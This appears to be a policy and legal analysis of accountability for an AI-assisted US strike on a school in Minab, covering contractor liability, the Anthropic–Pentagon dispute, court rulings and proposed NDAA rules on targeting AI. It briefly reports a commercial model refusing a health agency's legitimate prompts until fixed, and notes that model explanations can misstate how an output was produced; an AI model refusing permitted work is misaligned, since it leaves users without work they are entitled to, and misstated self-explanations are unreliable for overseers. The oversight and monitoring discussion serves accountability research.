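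Palantir's liability for its targeting software, Maven, might depend on what the military had told it to do about warnings that entries were old. If CENTCOM had told Palantir to leave the warnings out because they cluttered the screen, and Palantir had explained the danger, the company would probably be safe from liability. If the contract had required warnings and they did not work, Palantir's position would be much closer to Fluor's. If the contract was silent, the software would resemble the air conditioner. The maker of a commercial language model that the Pentagon bought more or less off the shelf could also have weaker protection than the maker of a custom-built missile guidance system, though no public evidence connects any language model to the school.

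Families would still face serious obstacles. Hencely was an American soldier on a base where Fluor had agreed to supervise its staff, and it is much less clear that a software company owes a duty of care to people in a building its customer bombs. The majority left room to protect contractors when a suit really challenges the military's own decision, and launching a Tomahawk is plainly a military decision. The majority also did not mention *Koohi*, so lower courts may keep applying that case to people the military has targeted. Justice Alito warned in dissent that such trials could expose sensitive documents and subject commanders to cross-examination, and the government can ask a court to keep state secrets out of a case. *Hencely* makes it possible to sue over software that failed to do what the military ordered, but probably not over bad targeting in general.

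### Kunduz and Kabul

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. After the aircraft moved away from its planned position, its targeting system pointed to an empty field, so the crew picked the nearest large building that fitted the description. When the aircraft moved back, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew kept the hospital as its target. The military accepted that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It denied that this was a war crime, saying the label was "typically reserved for intentional acts".

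In August 2021, the US military used drones to follow a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, believing the driver was preparing a bomb for the Islamic State. He actually worked for an American aid group. The military then fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law.

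| Attack | Deaths | Consequences for personnel | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | No charges or formal discipline | $61.8 million for the families of Iranian victims |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 42 | Administrative discipline for 16 people; no criminal charges | $6,000 for each death, $3,000 for each injury |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | 10 | None | Condolence payments offered; amounts not public |

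An official finding that troops broke the law clearly made some difference. It led to discipline after the Kunduz strike, though not to a trial, while no one was disciplined after the Kabul strike. Payments to victims' families had little to do with the legal merit of their claims. A family that lost someone on Flight 655 received about 40 times as much as one in Kunduz, very likely because a government was pressing a case for it at The Hague.

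After the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999, which also began with outdated information, the CIA, which had supplied the target, dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. For an error that started in an intelligence agency's files, that is probably the most realistic guide to what might follow Minab.

### Did AI open the accountability gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon, because the programmer could not foresee it, the commander did not choose it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Critics now argue similarly that when decision-support tools are used, everyone in the chain, from the engineers to the commander, contributes to the deaths, but nobody meets the test for a crime.

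The strikes in Kunduz and Kabul had the same outcome without a language model. Kumar cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who argue that so-called mistakes in American strikes often come from identifiable, predictable failures in the system. Kumar also lists inquiries, from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz in Syria in 2019, that looked at the rules of engagement without investigating possible war crimes. In these cases the accountability gap came from high standards of intent, state immunity, and a military that investigates itself, all of which would remain if CENTCOM removed every AI tool.

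This reply is right about where the gap came from, but AI can still widen it. Software gives more people an honest reason to believe something false, and an honest belief defeats the most serious charges. It adds suppliers who are hard to sue. It also speeds up the campaign, so reviewers have less time to notice a risk, and someone who never noticed a risk is careless at worst. The practical answer is to give a named officer the duty to check the software's output before each strike. Prosecutors could then prove dereliction much more easily, without anyone having to settle whether recklessness is a war crime.

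AI could also narrow the gap in responsibility, because software can record what people saw and did far more completely than they can remember it. After the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, investigators could compare the crew's accounts with data recorded by the Aegis system. The defense secretary approved the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) less than seven weeks after the shootdown, and the Pentagon published a version of it the same day.

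The Minab findings are still unpublished, although the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

### What investigators would need from the logs

A copy of the final recommendation would not be enough to establish what anyone knew. An investigator of an AI-assisted strike would need at least:

- the exact version of the model and of the platform around it, with their settings that day;
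- every question a user typed, every document the software retrieved to answer it, and the full answer;
- the screen as the officer saw it, including any date, score or rank, and anything the officer had to click to reveal;
- each warning, with the time it appeared and the name of the person who dismissed it or switched it off;
- which images and source files each reviewer opened, and for how long;
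- the test results, manuals and training that told users how far to trust the tool.

If the screen hid the entry's age, the officer's mistake looks more reasonable and the designer's choice less reasonable. If the log records that a reviewer opened last month's image of the playground and approved the target anyway, the mistake starts to look like recklessness or worse. If nobody opened any image, dereliction of duty is the natural charge.

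Investigators should rely first on the documents the tool retrieved, because its explanation of its own answer is weaker evidence. A language model can give a plausible reason for a label that had little to do with how it produced the label. Investigators also cannot count on recovering the original answer by asking the question again, because the same model may answer differently and a newer one very likely will. CENTCOM replaced Claude within months of the opening strikes. Unless someone kept the original answers, or at least the version of Claude in use on 28 February and the data it could access then, nobody can now find out what answers the officers received.

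## Limits set by the companies that supply the AI

Anthropic cannot provide those answers either, because it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Neither side disputed this in the lawsuit that led to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). But Anthropic did set conditions on Claude's use, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company on the eve of the war for refusing to drop two of them.

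### How a supplier's terms reach Maven

AI companies commonly sell their models with a usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do with the product. The policy binds a military customer like any other contract term. If the customer breaks it, the supplier can claim breach of contract or stop supplying, but an officer who ignores it commits no crime. Suppliers can write different policies for different markets. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

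Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, but the department mostly used Claude through other companies. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners, which had to accept Anthropic's policy. Palantir was one of these partners in its work on Maven. A Pentagon memorandum in the court record refers to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", the company that deals directly with the department.

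A restriction on Claude in Maven therefore depended on two agreements, one between Anthropic and the contractor and another between the contractor and the Pentagon. If an officer had used the model for something the policy barred, Anthropic's clearest claim would probably have been against the contractor. The contractor's agreement with the Pentagon, which is not public, would determine whether the contractor could then have enforced the same term against the Pentagon.

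### Why neither limit covered target lists

Anthropic insisted on barring the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive set out this position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He described fully autonomous weapons as ones that leave humans "out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically, and called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

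If an officer asks Claude to rank 50 suspected missile sites, reads the list and orders strikes on all of them, the limit on autonomous use does not apply, because a person ordered the attacks, even if the officer exercised very little judgement. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court ruling in the company's other lawsuit, describes an autonomous use as one in which Claude would independently identify a military target, determine that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the strike. Nothing on the public record suggests that Claude did more in Iran than help with the first of those steps.

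Anthropic's limit may have covered fewer weapons than the definition of autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which includes weapons supervised by an operator. Under Amodei's wording, the Pentagon could argue that a supervised weapon does not take humans out of the loop "entirely".

The surveillance limit protected only Americans. The policy expressly allowed foreign intelligence work, so Claude could summarise intercepted Iranian phone calls or help trace an Iranian commander. In early March Anthropic repeated that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits in full, Claude could still have done the same work on target lists in Iran, and CENTCOM could still have struck the school in Minab.

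### From ultimatum to war

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to it and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then spent three months exchanging draft clauses by email. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

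Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was a security risk and the second that national defence needed it.

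Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic replied that the department's latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was therefore less about what the Pentagon planned to do than about whether it would commit to these limits in writing.

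In a post at 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth went further in a post soon afterwards, forbidding any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The strikes on Iran began about nine and a half hours after Trump's post, assuming its timestamp is Washington time. US forces used Claude in the strikes under the six-month phase-out. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

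### What could Anthropic see or switch off?

The Pentagon made its written case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

The government later abandoned that argument. It did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after handing it over. A deployed model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

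Anthropic exerted its technical influence on Claude before delivery, when it trained the model. The D.C. Circuit gave this great weight, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California ruling describes one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The incident is a good reason to test a model before relying on it, but it is weak evidence that a military version would refuse an order in battle.

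After delivering Claude, Anthropic could only ask its partners how it was being used. An unnamed Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael cited this as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use. The appeals court also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which it said had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Commanders need to know that a tool will work, but a supplier that cannot see its product in use has few ways to check on a customer except by asking. If asking is grounds for exclusion, a usage policy on a classified network depends largely on the customer's willingness to follow it.

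### What the courts decided

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two statutes. The two cases had different results in both the early and the final rulings. In the first early ruling, in March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions in the case before her. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while that case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active conflict.

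| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a 2010 law on Pentagon systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic such a risk? | No | The Pentagon had ample support for saying so |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded it for refusing a contract term |
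| Due process | The government should have given notice first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The statutes explain only part of the difference. An American software company is more easily called "any person" than "an adversary". But the 2018 Act also concerns people who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product, and a company that openly refuses a contract term does not fit that description well. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

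The courts' disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile, because both were considering the same dispute. The appeals court's account is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, since any customer may stop buying from a seller who rejects an essential term. Lin's reading is more convincing on the wider bans. The appeals court's account does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated business, an order for which the government conceded it had no statutory basis. Lin also pointed to Michael's memorandum, which said that Anthropic's risk level had increased partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

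Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the appeals judges at the May hearing suggested that the unpredictability of AI, together with the Pentagon's lack of trust in the vendor, might justify the designation. In California, however, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability were enough, the Pentagon could also exclude the makers of ChatGPT and Grok, so the case for the designation depends nearly entirely on the lack of trust. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the ruling had made contractors' position more uncertain.

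The appeals court ruled two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and no settlement had become public by early December.

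Even if Anthropic won both lawsuits, that would not put Claude back in Maven. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier that sets limits. Neither is about whether any strike in Iran was lawful, how much a commander may rely on a language model, or whether Claude was in fact too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

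### The terms that other suppliers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that many of the department's other vendors had never raised the same concerns. His January strategy had already made "any lawful use" the standard term for all of these vendors.

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic and published some of the terms. They allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They also bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term in early March that prohibits intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys.

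The two companies' limits on surveillance ended up fairly close, but their limits on weapons were quite different. Anthropic's ban would have applied whatever the Pentagon's policy was, while OpenAI's depends on a rule that OpenAI did not make. OpenAI argued that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. The published terms support this best for Directive 3000.09, which they cite by its 2023 date. But that directive permits autonomous weapons that pass a senior review, so a contract tied to the 2023 version keeps that permission as well as the limits.

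OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo. Such a layer's ability to enforce a limit depends on the information available to it. It might detect a request for a file on an American citizen, but a request to rank 50 buildings looks the same whether the list is for a commander to study or for a drone to attack.

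Press accounts from the spring describe softer wording in Google's classified agreement. It reportedly allows any lawful government purpose, but adds that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons (including target selection), without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. Target selection is closer to Maven's work than anything in Anthropic's two limits. But "appropriate" is as undefined here as in Directive 3000.09, and saying that a product is not intended for a use is weaker than banning that use. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard in February without announcing any exceptions.

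ChatGPT and Grok were in Maven by September. The terms for their use there are not public and may differ from those the companies announced or reporters described in the spring.

### What does "lawful" add?

If the Pentagon uses AI for something the law already forbids, an "all lawful purposes" clause at most also gives the supplier a claim for breach of contract. That claim would be doubtful for a strike like the one in Minab, because attacking the naval base was a lawful purpose and a clause about purposes does not obviously cover careless execution.

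The "all lawful purposes" clause also lets the Pentagon decide disputed questions of law, such as whether oil facilities that fund a war are military objectives. A supplier that disagreed would have no say unless its contract gave that decision to someone else. On a classified network, the supplier would probably never learn that the question had come up.

"Lawful" uses include those the law does not address. For example, the law does not address whether a targeting screen must show an entry's age, so a screen that omits it is permitted. Amodei made a similar point about surveillance. AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of a person's life, and he believed existing law was not written with that in mind.

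Policy is the least stable of these limits. When Trump rescinded the White House rule on testing AI casualty estimates in June, a supplier that had only a lawful-use clause had no say in the change. If the supplier had copied the rule into its contract, the Pentagon would still have had to do that testing when the fighting resumed in July. Parnell's assurance in February that the department had no interest in the two disputed uses has the same weakness, because it described the department's intentions at the time and did not bind anyone afterwards.

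### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not the chief executive of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Company limits may also cause practical problems. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies, but if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would be useless to a crew facing an incoming missile. A headquarters that used models from four companies might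 also have to remember four different lists of banned tasks.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knew how its product failed. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing the department's expertise. His public case on autonomous weapons was mainly that current models were not reliable enough, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. A manufacturer that thinks its engine is unsafe for helicopters may refuse to sell it for that use without taking a military decision away from anyone. It also has a commercial reason to refuse, since soldiers or families may sue it over a failure.

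The democratic objection applies more strongly to the surveillance limit, because that limit rested partly on a political judgement about how a government should use data it may lawfully obtain. But the limit would have protected Americans from surveillance by their own government, and people who worry about such surveillance have good reason not to leave the safeguard entirely to the government.

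The two positions are compatible as long as the Pentagon can buy elsewhere and the supplier can refuse to sell. That is roughly what happened with Anthropic. The department moved Maven to other models within months, so the company's refusal never gave it a veto over American policy. A refusal by the only company able to supply a vital system would be a much harder case, and Congress would have better grounds to compel the sale. The larger danger in the present case is that engineers who think a model is unready will find it harder to persuade their employers to say so, if a company can lose its wider business for declining a contract term.

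A supplier can set a useful limit on a decision-support tool without gaining any control over strikes. For example, Palantir could promise in its contract that Maven will show the age of every target entry. The Pentagon could test that feature before accepting the software, and no one at Palantir would have to see any targets.

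## Rules proposed in Congress and in international talks

Congress could pass a law requiring Maven to show the age of every target entry, a requirement that neither Palantir nor the Pentagon could negotiate away. No current statute requires this. So far Congress has mostly ordered the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons. The draft fiscal 2027 NDAA, the yearly defence policy bill, contains much stronger rules but had not become law by early December.

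### What the Pentagon must already report

Each of the last three NDAAs added a reporting duty. The fiscal 2024 Act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 Act requires it to report regularly through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The 2026 Act added a policy on waivers of the directive's senior review and a framework for assessing AI models, both of which the Institute for Law & AI counts among the Act's notable AI provisions.

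If the Pentagon has finished the directive update due on 3 September without publishing it, the defence committees should have received a notice. But a notice only lets lawmakers object. The reporting duties also concern autonomous weapons, so they would not require the Pentagon to tell Congress if it replaced the language model in Maven.

### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA in June by 18 votes to 9. Democrats wrote most of the language on military AI, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to Arms Control Today. The main provision is Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Its opening would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" while keeping "appropriate human oversight".

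Section 1647 would turn the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but it doesn't specify how long an officer must spend on a target or what the officer must look at. It sorts systems into two levels of risk. An autonomous weapon reaches the higher level if its failure would pose at least a moderate risk to human life. Other AI reaches it if it uses private data or if its failure would severely affect its mission, and this definition doesn't mention harm to people. Maven would probably reach the higher level, because picking the wrong buildings as targets would severely affect its mission.

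Under the definition of **"ultimate human responsibility"**, a commander or operator would need to be able to understand the situation in which a weapon is operating, supervise or stop its use of force, and make sure that it complies with the law. The definition creates no offence and does not specify who must answer for a mistake. Section 1653 comes closer to assigning responsibility, because it requires regulations under which a review after a strike can identify the people who made the decisions.

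**Means of intervention.** Operators should be able to stop a weapon's use of force "at all stages" of a mission, but only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. The qualifications are partly sensible, since nobody can recall an artillery shell. But they also let a designer build a weapon that nobody can stop and use its design to justify the exception.

**Records.** Systems would have to keep their target selection data, their "decision logic" and a record of what human operators did. This clause would help investigators most, because it covers much of what they would need from the logs. A language model's logic is harder to record, because the model's own explanations are unreliable. The clause does not require the Pentagon to publish anything.

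**Testing and review.** The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defense secretary designates, would have to verify a system before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure it works in realistic conditions. The section would also require monitoring, set up before fielding, for changes in "data inputs" that could make the system fail. This is the closest the section comes to addressing stale intelligence.

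Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If a supplier released a new model every four months and the Pentagon treated each one as similar, one verification could cover nine versions. After a change of supplier, such as the switch from Claude to ChatGPT, the new model would be much harder to describe as a variant. Systems already in service would have to go through the same review as those not yet deployed.

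**Incident repository.** The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting. The reports would have to include cases in which a system selected the wrong target, even if nobody attacked the target. Near misses reveal a fault before it kills anyone. A separate clause would let operators raise concerns about a system "without fear of reprisal". Without that protection, few of them would report their own errors. CENTCOM staff reportedly believed that Maven would flag old entries, which would arguably count as a human-machine interaction failure, another category on the list.

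Under the proposed ban, the Pentagon could not use AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" unless another statute allowed it. The ban would not stop AI from recommending a launch or helping to choose nuclear targets. In the fiscal 2025 NDAA, Congress had only declared a policy that AI should not undermine the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

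Two further bans in the bill address the subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Both are weaker than Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) suggests. The bill forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so it permits weapons that meet that standard. Its ban on tracking people in the United States exempts activities that comply with existing law, so it would do very little for a company that feared lawful surveillance.

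### Do the definitions cover Claude and Maven?

Section 1647 covers some decision-support tools. It applies to lethal autonomous weapons and also to AI "used in lethal targeting engagements" that supports any of four tasks:

- validating a target, which means confirming that it meets the legal and operational criteria for attack, including its "identity and status";
- deciding to engage it;
- locating and tracking a target that someone has already designated;
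- working out the conditions and timing of the strike.

The bill's list of covered uses does not include nominating a target. If Maven sorts 1,000 buildings and puts the walled compound from the earlier example near the top, the bill probably doesn't cover the software. If an officer then asks a language model whether the compound is still a headquarters and uses the answer to validate the target, the bill applies because the model is supporting validation. Whether the bill covers the same software can therefore change from one question to the next. In practice, the Pentagon would have to review the whole platform or forbid staff to use parts of it for validation.

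The Pentagon could make two arguments against this reading. The four tasks are joined by "and", so its lawyers could contend that a tool must support all of them, but that is a strained interpretation because hardly any tool would qualify. The better argument is that the section exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", the same exclusion that keeps Maven outside Directive 3000.09.

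Applying that exception to Maven, however, would cancel most of the clause on targeting AI, and lawyers normally avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect. The exceptions also formally list "categories of autonomous weapon systems", and Maven is not an autonomous weapon system. The conflict probably comes from untidy drafting, because the committee took the exception from an earlier bill and added the clause on targeting AI without reconciling them. Section 1647 also refers to exemptions in its subsection (c) that are actually in subsection (d). Congress should fix the conflict, because Pentagon lawyers would otherwise be the first to interpret it, and an outsider would struggle to get a court to correct them.

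The last clause on scope would matter most in a war like the one with Iran. It bars anyone from reading the section as "preventing the rapid development and deployment" of AI-based military capabilities in a crisis, conflict or war. The Pentagon could rely on this clause to add a new language model to Maven during a campaign before finishing the review. The clause would be a weak justification for failing to keep records, since saving a log does not delay a strike.

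Other parts of the bill cover Claude's kind of work more clearly. Section 1650 would require AI suppliers to include "clearly cited sources" in anything their product generates or summarises for the Pentagon. The section responds to concern about foreign propaganda, but it would also apply to a summary about an Iranian compound. An officer reading that summary would see that the label "headquarters" came from one database entry. The section does not require the entry's date, but the Pentagon's AI chief would write the detailed standards and could add that requirement.

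Section 1652 would require contractors to list the models in their products, with version numbers and the data sources the models use, and to be able to supply an updated list within 48 hours. An investigator could then find out which model was in Maven on the day of a strike, although the list would not include the model's answers.

Section 1649 orders a study of whether AI is weakening soldiers' essential skills and encouraging overreliance. It expressly includes any "decision support tool". Section 1647 omits that phrase, which clearly describes software like Maven, and the omission gives the Pentagon another argument for reading Section 1647 narrowly.

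### How the other bills differ

Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which became the basis of the committee's text. It called for "continuous and rigorous human oversight", which the committee softened to "appropriate". It also required a warrant before the Pentagon could use AI to track someone in the United States, but the committee removed that requirement. Unlike the committee's text, the Coons-Reed bill had no incident repository and no clause naming AI that supports targeting. It covered any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department uses, subject to the exception for systems that are not weapons, so its effect on Maven was even less certain than that of the committee's text.

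Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The act is the source of the phrase "ultimate human responsibility," and Arms Control Today reports that the committee adopted substantial portions of it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) says that Kelly's provision would effectively override President Trump's June order to remove barriers to deploying AI. This overstates the provision's effect. A statute would outrank the order, but Kelly's provision shares the order's aim of using more AI and has its own wartime clause.

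Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) describes Maven's work most precisely. It covers only autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets" in support of decisions to use force, and it requires accountable individuals for each system. The bill would set requirements for Maven if Maven is part of such a weapon system, but it would not settle whether it is.

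Senator Elissa Slotkin's simpler AI Guardrails Act would ban autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation, and would ban the use of AI to surveil Americans or launch nuclear weapons. None of these bans would affect a target list that an officer approves. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, which the committee's text allows.

In the House, by contrast, the Armed Services Committee approved a draft in early June, Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. The draft told the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a list of examples that includes target development and "engagement recommendation",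 which plainly covers Maven.

| Proposal | Does it cover a tool that only recommends targets? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text | Yes, if the tool helps to validate a target or plan a strike | Review, testing, records and incident reports |
| Coons-Reed | Unclear | Review and testing |
| Kelly-Subramanyam | Possibly, as an "artificial intelligence capability" | Human responsibility over the use of force |
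| Schiff | Only if the tool is part of a weapon system | Design rules and accountable individuals |
| Slotkin | No | Three bans |
| Gillibrand | Only for nuclear targeting | A ban on AI in that role |
| House committee text | Yes | Guidelines that the Pentagon writes |

The House draft covers more of Maven's work than the Senate draft but lets the Pentagon decide what the rules require. The Senate draft imposes firmer requirements on fewer tasks. Combining the House draft's scope with the Senate draft's requirements would be better than either draft alone.

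### Where the bill stands

The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. Democrats in both chambers objected to the Iran war, not to the AI provisions. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that by backing defence legislation "we are de facto supporting this war with no end in sight". Kelly voted against the Senate draft in committee even though it contained his own provision.

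The party that wrote most of the AI rules was therefore also delaying the bill containing them. House Republicans added another obstacle by arranging to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that Act, and Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass it.

Lawmakers were still settling the NDAA's contents in early December, so none of the AI provisions is certain to become law yet. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and negotiators often replace a disputed requirement with a report or a briefing. The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons looks the most likely to survive, because it has had support from both parties since 2023 and forbids something the Pentagon does not say it wants to do. The review of targeting software is more at risk, since it would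 take time and money and the House has offered a milder alternative.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before new members take office in January, it expires and lawmakers must start over. Democrats will then control both chambers. Reed and Smith are in line to lead the two armed services committees, which would let them put stricter language in the first draft instead of asking Republicans to accept it. They could restore "continuous and rigorous" oversight and the warrant rule, and add target nomination to the list of covered tasks. They could also subpoena records and call Maven's managers to testify without the president's signature.

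New statutes would still need the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Congress last overrode a veto of an NDAA on 1 January 2021, after Trump had rejected the bill over unrelated issues. Democrats will have more leverage over spending, since the Pentagon cannot operate for long without money from Congress. They could make funds for Maven conditional on a test of how it handles outdated entries.

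### Should the rules be binding?

The argument for putting these rules in a statute is that presidents and defense secretaries have shown how easily they can remove rules set by the executive branch. Trump rescinded the White House rule on casualty estimates between two phases of the same war. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged both committees to keep final authority over lethal autonomous weapons with service members. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, written by Rocco for the same group, praised the reviews and the incident repository. Both statements focus on autonomous weapons, which were not the problem in Minab.

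The military's first argument against binding rules is that software changes in weeks, while Congress may take years to correct a badly written definition. An enemy that skips required reviews could field a better tool first, while American commanders waited with an older one. Some lawmakers share the impatience. In its November *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains of the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields".

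That case is persuasive for weapons that must react in seconds, and the Senate draft already exempts systems that defend against sudden or massed attacks by firing at equipment. It is less persuasive for software that helps officers study buildings. Keeping a log, citing a source and reporting a near miss would take almost no time during an operation. Review before fielding is a burden, but a short deadline for the reviewers would be better than an exemption for any war. Maven does most of its targeting in wartime, so such an exemption could remove the review when a faulty update would do the most harm.

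### The UN talks and the 2023 declaration

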